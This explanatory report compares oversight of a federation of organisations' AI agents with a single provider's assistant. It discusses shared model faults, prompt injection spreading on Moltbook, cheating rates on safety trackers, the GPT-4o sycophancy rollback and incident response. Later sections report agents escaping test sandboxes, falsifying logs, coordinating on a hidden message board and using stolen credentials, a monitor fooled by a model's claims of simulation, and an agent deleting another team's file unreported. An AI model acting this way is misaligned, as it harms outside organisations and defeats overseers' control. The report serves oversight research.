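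In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, they receive the same ranking, so the second firm hires the candidate ranked second. If the second firm used its own recruiter instead, it would choose from a separate ranking with different mistakes.

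Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled two firms that each choose between their own recruiters and a shared hiring algorithm. They proved that, under fairly natural conditions, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that each firm does best to adopt whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. Hospitals choosing a base model could face the same problem. If each picks the most accurate model available, they will end up with the same one, and a second opinion from another hospital will be much less useful.

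The loss is limited, at least in hiring. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) extended the model to any number of firms. They proved that when each firm chooses its source of advice in its own interest, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable. They find this reassuring, although losing half would still be a large loss.

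The guarantee also requires that each source be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The guarantee weakens as a source becomes more systematically biased, and in the extreme case the loss has no limit. A shared model that consistently underrates applicants who write in a minority language would have this kind of bias.

Average results can also hide what happens to individuals. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so not every rejection was a mistake. But when one firm's model underrates an applicant, the next firm's model may make the same error.

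### Many tuned models, few base models

The models in these comparisons came from many developers. A real federation could have much less variety, because most communities would tune somebody else's base model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open-weight models and the tuned versions published on Hugging Face. In February 2026, 69% of new tuned versions were based on Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 11% on Meta's Llama. Qwen's share had been 1% in January 2024. By March 2026, Qwen also had 46% of downloads (942 million of about 2.04 billion).

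If all 200 members of the invented federation tuned open-weight models and chose them in the same proportions, 138 would depend on Qwen and 22 on Llama. A fault in one Qwen release would probably reach fewer than 138 members, because the family includes many sizes and generations. Downloads are also a rough guide to use, because automated software downloads the same model repeatedly and a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people. Still, Lambert and Brand found similar trends in other usage data.

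The number of models derived from Qwen has kept growing. A Hugging Face report from the summer of 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 of them, compared with 82,506 derived from Google's models. By the end of November the Qwen figure had passed 170,000, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), this growth can sustain itself because developers who adopt a model publish new versions of it, which attract more developers.

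Dominance of this kind can fade. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads before late 2022, then lost ground to individuals and online communities. But many of those newcomers adapt or repackage other people's base models. Longpre and colleagues also saw signs of a new concentration around two Chinese model families, Qwen and DeepSeek. Email and web certificates likewise came to depend on a few large providers, although their protocols are open to anyone.

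Choosing models from different countries may protect against shared faults less than it seems to. Most of the US open-weight models with more than 100 billion parameters published between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article from the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻. A member that chose an American model for variety could end up with the same base model as other members. It might not find out, because A2A's agent card has no field for the underlying model.

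Tuning a base model doesn't necessarily remove its errors. In one of Kim and colleagues' collections, two Llama models built on the same language model gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But tuning can change refusals a great deal, as Hawkins and colleagues found when they tuned copies of the same models in different languages. A federation built on one base model could therefore have the problems of both arrangements, with factual errors that every member shares and a few members whose safeguards are much weaker than the rest.

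### What independence costs

Members could use base models from different suppliers, with different training data, and run them on different companies' computers, but the measured benefit of changing suppliers is small. In Chen's mixed-subject test, the average correlation between failures was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

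Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps to explain why lower correlation may achieve little. If two systems have failure rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their failures, they both fail with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two systems each fail in 10% of cases, they fail together in 4.2% of cases when their failures have a correlation of 0.36, and in 3.3% when the correlation is 0.26. But if one system in the less correlated pair fails in 15% of cases instead, that pair fails together in 4.3% of cases, so the lower accuracy cancels the benefit of variety.

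Gorbett and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 15 open-weight models that judged the same claims. They used classifiers trained on the models' internal activity to read whether each model judged a claim true. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

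If the federation used five base models instead of one, it would also have to pay for five sets of expert safety tests, and it would have less experience with each model. If all 200 members used the same model and pooled their records, they would see the one-in-a-million fault about twice a month. If the fault were in only one of five equally popular models, they would see it about once every two and a half months.

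It therefore makes sense to seek independence mainly where one system checks another. The pharmacist's 200 checked translations could help the hospital choose a second model by showing which candidates fail on different instructions from the first. The hospital can find some shared errors without an expert. Gorbett and colleagues suggest giving two models a statement and its opposite separately, such as "the new dose is larger than the old one" and "the new dose is smaller than the old one". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. This test misses cases where both models confidently choose the wrong statement, so it can't show that they are reliable. A simple program that compares the numbers in the original with those in the translation would probably share fewer weaknesses with a language model than another language model would.

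A universal provider could also build in checks like these and run several different models behind one assistant. A federation has to get its members to choose different models. It could, for instance, cap each base model at 40% of members, which would limit a fault in any one model to 80 organisations. Some members would then have to give up the model they consider best, and much of the benefit would go to the others.

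## Who can oversee AI systems that belong to different organisations?

Choosing different models does little about faults that arise between systems. If the vehicle comes an hour late on Friday afternoon, the hospital's record of what its agent sent and the city's record of what its agent did may both look fine. In a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues work out who could detect and stop such failures.

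### Three tiers and four practices

Reid and colleagues sort arrangements by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. The three tiers are a single organisation, a federation and an open network. An organisation trusts its own agents because it knows where they came from, and members of a federation trust one another on the basis of their shared framework. In an open network, an agent has to verify what it can and treat everyone it deals with as a possible attacker.

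Four practices become harder from tier to tier:

| Practice | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share a framework | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attribution*: finding out which agent caused an outcome and who answers for it | The organisation can keep one set of identities and logs | Each member holds part of the record | Many agents have no identity that others can check |
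| *Authorisation*: making sure that someone has sanctioned each action | The organisation sets and withdraws every permission | A member cannot undo a deal or a data transfer alone | Nobody can shut down an agent whose owner has lost control of it |
| *Oversight*: watching what agents do and stepping in | Staff can see everything but may not keep up | Each member sees its own agents and misses the wider pattern | No operator is in a position to watch the whole |
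| *Evaluation*: establishing that the system is fit for its purpose | The organisation can test all its agents together | No member can put the others' agents into its own test | The other agents are unknown and keep changing |

Reid and colleagues illustrate authorisation with a company whose agent negotiates for several days to buy server hardware. Partway through, the company lowers the agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000. Inside one organisation, a manager could cancel the order, but here the seller has already accepted it, so the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

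An organisation can leave the first tier by accident. If a shop builds its service agent for human customers and one customer sends a personal agent to make a complaint, the shop's system now includes an unknown outside agent.

Few organisations connect their agents to other organisations' agents yet, so most evidence on failures in the other two tiers comes from simulations and experiments run in public.

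### Messages that arrive intact and mislead

Agents often pass work to each other in ordinary language, which makes it easy to leave things out. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes an accurate summary to a booking agent, which assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with a field for the departure airport would have prevented this, because the booking agent would have found the field empty and asked.

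Forms don't help when two organisations define a field differently, as the hospital and the city did with "urgent". Reid and colleagues expect the same problem with words such as "deadline" and "authorised". They cite a study in which poor coordination between agents caused roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems. But they cite it for agents inside one organisation, and they have no figure for how often organisations misread each other's fields.

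False information can also spread through shared files, even between agents built on models from different companies. In the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit organisation Sage, such agents share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. A Claude model, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days looking for it, although people kept telling them that there was no list.

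Agents can also disclose too much. Developers train most models to deal with one user at a time, and the models are poor at keeping track of who is allowed to know what. In tests that Reid and colleagues cite, models that summarised meetings between several parties leaked private information about 40% of the time, even when explicitly instructed to protect it. If a hospital's agent leaked a diagnosis to the city, the hospital would have no way to delete the city's copy.

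### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into text that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if its owner had given them. This matters more when agents read each other's output, because the instructions can include an order to repeat them, which spreads them from one agent to another (Fortune, 2026).

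Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, let researchers look for such attacks outside the laboratory. Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), by Riegler and Gautam, covers 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the site's first 72 hours. They found injection attempts in 506 posts (2.6%). One account wrote 60 of these, nearly all identical, and the example they print is only a request for other agents to upvote a post and follow an account.

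Later counts are higher, partly because they measure different things. Keane's *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) classified 13,799 of 137,014 items (10.1%) as injections. It also reports a rate of 18.85% for an earlier sample, but its counts for that sample, 4,209 injections in 47,735 items, come to 8.8%. *No Agent's Land* examines 228,684 posts from 17 days and classifies 18.28% of them as toxic, manipulative or malicious, a much broader category than injections. Riegler says in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that people were manipulating the bots too.

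All these figures count attempts. To predict whether an injection will spread, a federation would need to know what share of the agents that receive it obey and pass it on. Suppose each compromised agent sends the instructions to 20 others. If 4% of recipients obey, each case leads to 0.8 new ones on average, and the outbreak dies out after about five cases. If 10% obey, each case leads to two, and the number of new cases doubles every round until most of the 200 members have at least one. Nobody has published the share of recipients that obey on Moltbook.

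Reid and colleagues cite an experiment that gives some idea of how readily models follow each other. When researchers added one persuasive agent to a group debate and had it argue for false answers, the group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points.

Members can defend themselves by having one agent read outside text and rewrite it for a second agent. The first agent has no permission to do anything else, so a malicious instruction that fools it can do little harm, and rewriting disrupts many of these instructions before they reach the second agent. A serious drawback for the hospital is that the first agent may change a dose when it rewrites a message about medicines. The dose would have to be sent separately, in a field that accepts only a number and a unit.

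### Shared supplies and prices

Some failures can happen without an error or an attacker. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left at the end of each month doubles, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. Five fishing agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake is empty in the third month.

GovSim, a simulation that Reid and colleagues describe, puts groups of language models in charge of a shared fishery, pasture or polluted environment. Given neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have sustained it. The study is from 2024, so current models may do better, and telling them to preserve the resource may help. But a member whose agent holds back will lose out to members whose agents don't. In the invented federation, 40 hospitals' agents might each reserve a spare wheelchair-accessible vehicle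 every Friday, just in case, leaving none in the city for anyone else. Reid and colleagues recommend quotas or prices enforced by the shared framework, drawing on Elinor Ostrom's finding that lasting commons have monitoring and graduated penalties. A quota also requires somebody to count how many vehicles each hospital uses.

Agents that set prices can harm customers without exchanging messages. Suppose two petrol stations charge €1.60 a litre, and each has software that checks the other's price every few minutes. If one cuts its price to €1.58, the other matches it within minutes, so the cut brings in no customers and both earn less. If one raises its price to €1.62 and the other follows, both earn more. Software that learns from these results will tend to stop undercutting, even though nobody has told it to collude.

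Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. They report that profit margins rose by roughly 36% where two or three stations competed. The software was not based on language models, but other researchers have produced similar behaviour in simulations with language models.

Members profit from this failure at their customers' expense, so a framework that relies on members to report problems will probably never detect it. Somebody has to compare prices across all the sellers. Even then, prices that rise together are weak evidence of coordination, because the cost of crude oil may have gone up for everyone.

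### Two hundred consistent programs and an unfair result

A lender can treat every applicant consistently and still discriminate. At the bank Santander's AI laboratory, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated 200 programs that decide on credit for two groups of applicants. The groups are equally creditworthy, but one has sparse credit records, so estimates about its members are less certain. Each program lowers an applicant's score to allow for this:

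score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

Here λ is the program's degree of caution. The simulation sets the uncertainty at 0.65 for people with sparse records and 0.30 for everyone else. Suppose two applicants, one with a sparse record and one without, both have an estimate of 0.50, and the program approves scores above 0.25. With λ at 0.3, they score 0.305 and 0.41, and both get credit. With λ at 0.6, they score 0.11 and 0.32, and the program refuses the one with the sparse record.

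The local check required each program to give the same decision to any two applicants with the same score. Every program always passed, because the score already included the penalty. All 200 programs became more cautious in response to the same signal about loan losses, and the difference between the two groups' approval rates rose from 5 to 41 percentage points. In a second version, a monitor tracked this difference across all the programs. Whenever it exceeded 5 points, the monitor restricted a tenth of the programs and applied a correction proportional to the excess. The difference then stayed at 5.2 points.

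The simulation shows that this can happen but not how often, because De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues built the growing caution into it. The programs are simple formulas inside one institution, and the monitor measures the true difference without delay. Separate organisations would find the problem harder to notice. If 40 housing associations each screened tenants with a consistent rule of this kind, all could pass their own audits while people with short rental histories found nowhere to live.

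### Why each member's model needs its own test

A shared framework also requires information about how each agent behaves on its own. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often an agent cheats, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case that would matter in any shared system. An agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

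Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Members could not have inferred a model's rate from its developer, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs. Members who run their own copies of open-weight models have reason for caution, because according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), those from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, though Gemini 3.8 Flash and the closed Grok 4.7 cheated even more.

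Cheating rates from different tests are hard to compare. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results from the British government's AI Security Institute, which gave each model 475 runs on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. With 475 runs, a measured rate of 12.6% is compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 16%, so the test can't rank these three models. To compare its members, a federation would have to use the same test for all of them.

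Overseers cannot rely on asking an agent whether it cheated. AISI found that models did not consistently admit attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules.

Public trackers test models as developers release them, but a member's agent has its own instructions and tools, and perhaps tuning that has changed its conduct. The broadcaster could test its agent on 25 scenarios from its own work, running each five times. If the agent never cheated in those 125 runs, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as 2.4%.

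### Identifiers and shared logs

Reid and colleagues propose giving every running copy of an agent an identifier that leads to a responsible person or organisation. The site Moltbook, which lacked such identifiers, had 1.5 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz found that only about 17,000 people had set them up, as SecurityWeek reports. That is an average of 88 agents each. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that one operator can run many agents and deny owning them, and can make a view look popular faster than anyone can check who holds it.

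An operator with 88 identities could write itself 87 good reviews, which would ruin any system in which agents rate each other. If identifiers can be traced to their owners, the system can count all 87 reviews as one. A federation can trace them fairly easily because it knows its 200 members, who lose little autonomy by having to register an agent before it can deal with the others. An open network would need some proof that each owner is a different person, such as a state document or a telephone number. No widely trusted body issues identifiers based on such proof, and any body that did would hold a list of who owns which agent.

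Shared logs cost more. Reid and colleagues' scheme works much like Kühlewind and Birkholz's, in which each organisation records its own part. Even a complete and accurate record may not show who was at fault. The decisive step can be hard to find among thousands, and sometimes there isn't one because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable, as with the 40 hospitals and their spare vehicles. The framework would then have to divide responsibility by a rule that the members had agreed beforehand.

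A joint log of discharges would contain addresses, diagnoses and the habits of staff, which a security flaw could expose. On Moltbook, Wiz found an exposed key that let anyone read and change the site's entire database, including private messages between agents. Members can reduce the risk if each keeps its own part of the log and releases it only for an investigation. They can also replace names and other details with placeholders, which separate software fills in when it delivers a message. But if the log hides a patient's dose as well as their name, an investigator cannot see that the dose was wrong.

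A member that joins a shared log must also keep records in the common format for as long as the other members require, even if its own community would prefer to delete conversations after a week.

### Joint tests

Testing agents one at a time can't reveal failures that arise when they interact, so Reid and colleagues recommend that members connect their agents in a shared trial environment. The members could introduce a false contact list, an injected instruction or a sudden shortage of vehicles, and observe what happens.

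Trials could cover only a tiny part of what might happen. The Friday afternoon discharge involves three agents, and 200 members can form 1,313,400 different groups of three. The same starting conditions can also lead to different results, so each trial needs repeating. The federation would have to concentrate on combinations that are common or dangerous, such as a hospital, a transport service and a translator. Results also go out of date, because the agents change and adapt to one another. A booking agent that passed its test alongside a handful of competitors may behave differently six months later alongside dozens.

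Joint tests can use invented patients instead of real records, so the loss of privacy is modest. The loss of autonomy is greater. A firm that submits its negotiating agent to a joint test shows its competitors how the agent bargains. If every change of model required a new joint test, a small member might also have to wait weeks to fix a clumsy translation. A member can test against copies of its own agent instead, but they interpret messages the same way, so the test will probably miss misunderstandings that could arise with other members' agents.

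### Watching the whole population

Price collusion and the credit example are visible only to someone who compares many members' results. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a general measure for this, which compares what a group of agents is doing with what its overseers expect:

M₂ = 1 − D / log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of proportions. M₂ is 1 when observed and expected behaviour match exactly and 0 when they have nothing in common. If the city's agents normally accept 90% of transport requests and refuse 10%, but one week refuse 30%, M₂ falls only to about 0.95. An alarm set at 0.9 would therefore miss a tripling of the refusal rate.

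In a second simulation, agents shifted among permitted actions before they began to take a prohibited one. M₂ gave a median of 65 time steps' warning before the violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that watched only for the prohibited action. The comparison favours M₂ because de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues designed the drift to begin with harmless changes, and they say the result doesn't show a general advantage.

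For a federation, the hardest part of using the formula is deciding what counts as "expected". One hospital may refuse more requests because its model is faulty, and another because its community has decided to reserve vehicles for dialysis patients, yet the measure gives both the same score. If the federation sets one expectation for everybody, members have to justify each local rule that makes them unusual, but if members set their own, a careless one can define its faults as normal. A reasonable compromise is for members to set their own expectations for most outcomes, share a common one for a few, such as refusals of urgent requests, and explain any change they make to their figures.

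Monitoring also requires sensitive data. Detecting a gap in approval rates between groups requires records of who belongs to which group, and many organisations avoid keeping them. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn that the same monitoring systems could be used to watch workers or customers. Reporting totals instead of individual records would reduce this danger, although in a small town the total for a minority may cover only three families. Banks have tried sharing less. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, which Reid and colleagues mention, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customers' data.

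### What a single provider can see

The provider of a universal assistant can oversee it without a formal agreement between organisations. The provider can test the whole system before release, and would probably notice if refusals tripled in one city. Monitoring requires no new transfer of data between organisations, because the provider already holds everybody's conversations. However, users lost some privacy when 200 organisations handed their records to one company.

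A provider that can see all the traffic may still be unable to oversee it. If the 200 organisations each produced 500 exchanges a day, having people review each one for a minute would take 1,667 hours a day, or about 208 full-time reviewers. To keep reviewers from approving actions without thinking, Reid and colleagues suggest sending them only risky or irreversible actions, and adding known errors to the queue to measure how many they catch. Software has to check the rest, and if a provider uses its own model for this, it may miss errors that the model shares with the copies it is checking.

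Outsiders see much less of how AI systems fail than the organisations that run them. Reid and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents mainly record harms that are already public, while organisations find many subtler failures internally and keep quiet about them to protect their reputations. InternetUA notes that most public data on model safety come from the developers' own tests. Gray Swan could measure cheating from outside because it only had to give each model tasks and watch what it did, but it would need the provider's records to find a gap in approval rates across a million conversations.

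A federation gives outsiders more sources of information. The hospital, the city and the patient's family can each ask a different organisation for its account of what happened, and a member harmed by another's mistake has a reason to report it. But no member can see the whole pattern unless all of them contribute data. A universal provider could come close to combining independent scrutiny with a view of the whole pattern by letting an independent auditor search its logs, plant test cases in its live service and publish what it finds.

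## How quickly can a fault be found and repaired?

An auditor may find a fault in a provider's logs, but people remain at risk until somebody fixes it. Suppose a new version of a shared model halves some doses in translated medicine instructions. Somebody has to notice the wrong doses (*detection*) and tell people who can act (*reporting*). Those people have to stop the wrong instructions from going out (*containment*), correct every affected system (*repair*) and make a repeat less likely (*learning*). How long this takes depends largely on who holds the records and who holds the model's weights.

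| Stage | Universal assistant | Federation on a hosted model | Federation whose members hold weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The provider can search every conversation | The host sees the traffic, and members see what happened afterwards | Each member sees only its own records |
| Reporting | Staff tell their colleagues | A member tells the host, which can tell the others | Somebody has to find and warn every member that runs the model |
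| Containment | The provider changes one service | The host restricts the model, or a member switches off its own agent | Each member switches off its own agent |
| Repair | The provider restores an earlier version | The host restores the model, and members check their instructions and tuned versions | Each member installs, retunes and retests its own copy |
| Learning | The provider decides what to test next and what to publish | The host and the members each hold part of the evidence | Members learn from each other only if they share reports |

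### One provider withdraws an update

In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and had to take the change back within days. The new version was *sycophantic*, which means that it told users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates of most steps in the response:

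| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff conclude that the model is misbehaving, and late that night they change its system prompt to limit the harm |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its account of what went wrong |

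ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI completed the repair about two days after staff were sure of the problem, a speed that two hundred independent operators would struggle to match. But it had also delivered the fault to everyone in about a day.

The fault came from the last stage of training, which rewards answers that score well on several signals. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded flattery. Together with other changes, it weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

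Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. Results on the standard tests looked good, though none of those tests measured sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. With one provider, the decision to overrule the testers exposed every user. In a federation, some members might have shared the testers' doubts and waited, but they would have needed to know about the update and what it changed. OpenAI didn't announce it in advance and explained too little about the changes in its release notes.

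A federation on a hosted model would get most of the benefit of such a rollback, because the host can restore the old version for everybody. The rollback would not fix the copy of a member that had tuned the faulty version, since that copy would have the fault in its own weights. The member would have to repeat its tuning on the restored version, which OpenAI's platform will no longer allow from January 2027.

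Restoring a model also doesn't undo what people have done on its advice. After a week of halved doses, somebody has to work out which patients received them and call their families. A central provider could find the conversations quickly, but hospital staff know the patients, have their phone numbers and can send a nurse.

### Two hundred separate repairs

When members hold the weights, nobody can roll back a faulty version in this way, as Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute remarked after the GPT-4o episode. The old file keeps working on every computer that has a copy, and others may have adapted it and republished it under a new name. A member that started from one of these adaptations may not know that the warning applies to it.

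An invented example shows how long the repair might take. Suppose that all 200 members run the faulty version, that 5% of them never update, and that half of the remaining 190 who are still exposed update every seven days. The number still exposed after *t* days is

10 + 190 × (1/2)^(t/7).

| Days after the correction | Members still exposed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 7 | 105 |
| 14 | 58 |
| 28 | 22 |
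| 56 | 11 |

These numbers are illustrative, not measured. A half-life of seven days may be optimistic for tuned models, because an adapter trained on the old weights may not work properly with the new ones. The broadcaster would then have to retrain its adapter and repeat its safety tests, including 40 hours of reading answers.

After 28 days, 22 members are still exposed, and ten of them will never update. Faster updating by the other members would not help the users of those ten. If the half-life were two days instead of seven, ten members would still be exposed. Cutting them off from the federation would protect the other members but not the ten members' own users.

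Slow updating helps when the update itself is faulty. Suppose the 200 members start with a sound version and install a faulty new one at the same pace. If somebody notices the fault after three days, as with GPT-4o, about 49 members will have installed it, and the other 151 can wait. A universal provider could get similar protection by releasing an update to a quarter of its users first and watching what happens. The other three-quarters would then also wait longer for urgent corrections, unless the provider used a faster procedure for those.

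Members can contain some faults without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's first measure on the Sunday night was to change the system prompt, and a federation could send its members a paragraph of instructions within minutes. Each member would still need somebody on duty to install it. In the case of the halved doses, the paragraph could tell the model to refuse medicine instructions altogether until the repair is ready.

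### What happened after Heartbleed

The best measurements of how independent operators repair a shared fault come from ordinary software. OpenSSL is a free program that many websites use to encrypt their connections. In April 2014 its developers announced and corrected a flaw known as Heartbleed. The flaw let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and secret keys. Each operator then had to install the correction.

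Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, repeatedly scanned the internet to see which sites were still vulnerable. They estimated that 24 to 55% of encrypted sites among the million most popular had been vulnerable at first. Two days after the announcement, 11% still were, and almost two months later about 3% were. Dividing these figures shows that between 20 and 46% of the affected sites remained exposed after two days, and roughly 5 to 13% after two months. Website operators therefore started repairs much faster than the members in the invented example, but may have left a larger share unrepaired. The researchers saw the first attempts to exploit the flaw within a day of the announcement.

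Emailing operators a warning helped, but most of those warned still did not install the correction promptly. About three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues emailed the operators of some of the servers that were still vulnerable. Soon afterward, 39.5% of these servers had the correction, compared with 26.8% in a group whose operators had not yet received an email. Many operators who installed the correction did not replace their certificates, even though attackers might already have copied their sites' secret keys. Only about a tenth of the vulnerable sites replaced their certificates in the following month.

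The researchers knew whom to email because a harmless test message reveals whether a server has the flaw. A federation could similarly send every translation agent the same ten medicine instructions each morning and check the doses that come back. This would find a frequent fault quickly, but if a model halved one dose in 500, the checks would take about seven weeks on average to reveal it in any one agent.

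### Lists and response teams

Operators of ordinary software have built institutions for passing on warnings. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known flaw a number, such as CVE-2014-0160 for Heartbleed. Suppliers can use the number to state which version corrects a flaw, scanning software can look for it, and two organisations can be sure they are discussing the same problem. National response teams connect people who find flaws with people who can fix them, and warn operators who may be exposed. Similar organisations also exchange warnings through shared centres. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) offers public bodies free enrolment in a multi-state centre of this kind, according to its page on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

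A federation could use all of these for faults in its servers and agent software, but they work less well for faults in a model's behaviour. An administrator can check in seconds whether a server runs an affected version of OpenSSL. If the broadcaster's model halves doses, however, the fault may exist only in its tuned copy and only for certain phrases in one language. A warning would have to include example sentences for other members to test on their own models. The federation would also have to know which members started from the same base model, which A2A's agent cards don't record.

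### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

A series of accidents during AI companies' own safety tests shows that detection can take a long time even when one company holds all the records. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), they had escaped from an isolated test of hacking ability and gone looking for the answers. KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on its own.

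Mission Local reported in September that OpenAI had seen irregular activity as early as May. Around 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board where they left notes for one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, so a search of those logs could have missed what they did. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the breach.

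The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search. On 23 July staff stopped all cybersecurity tests and began to review 141,006 test runs. By the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but somebody had left a connection open by mistake. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so detection took about three months or more, and the period from the start of the search to publication took a week.

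Automatic checks at PyPI, the public repository for Python software, worked much faster. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package there, and the checks removed it after about an hour, long before anyone at PyPI could have learned from Anthropic where it came from. By then 15 systems had run the package, including one at a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An independent operator can contain a fault that it doesn't understand, but the fault can still do damage within the first hour.

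Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It happened in January, and the July search missed it. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, whose independent investigation covers all four incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as severe. A federation could hardly run this search, because two hundred organisations would each have to look for the same signs in records kept in different formats, and some would already have deleted theirs.

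The September disclosure also corrected the July one. In July, Anthropic had blamed the incidents mainly on faulty test arrangements and said that the models mistook real systems for simulated ones. After closer study, it concluded that the models had ignored considerable evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued their task. A company that investigates itself can get the cause wrong even when it publishes quickly and in good faith. In this case, closing the internet connection would have fixed the test arrangements but not the models' recklessness. In a simulated repeat of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

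Monitoring software can make the same mistake as human investigators. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, missed the PyPI incident when Anthropic tried it on the old records, because the reasoning repeatedly described the surroundings as a simulation and the monitor accepted this. Monitors that block dangerous actions while a model is running reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

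All four incidents took place in test environments built by a single outside partner, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem with a shared supplier. Anthropic's explanation also includes the models' conduct. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new practices for everyone who tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Testers should check before each test that the environment is sealed, state its limits as instructions and watch each run live. Anthropic can press outside organisations to adopt these practices because it controls their access to the models. The host of a federation's model would have similar leverage over members, but a developer that has published its weights would not.

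### Who has to be told

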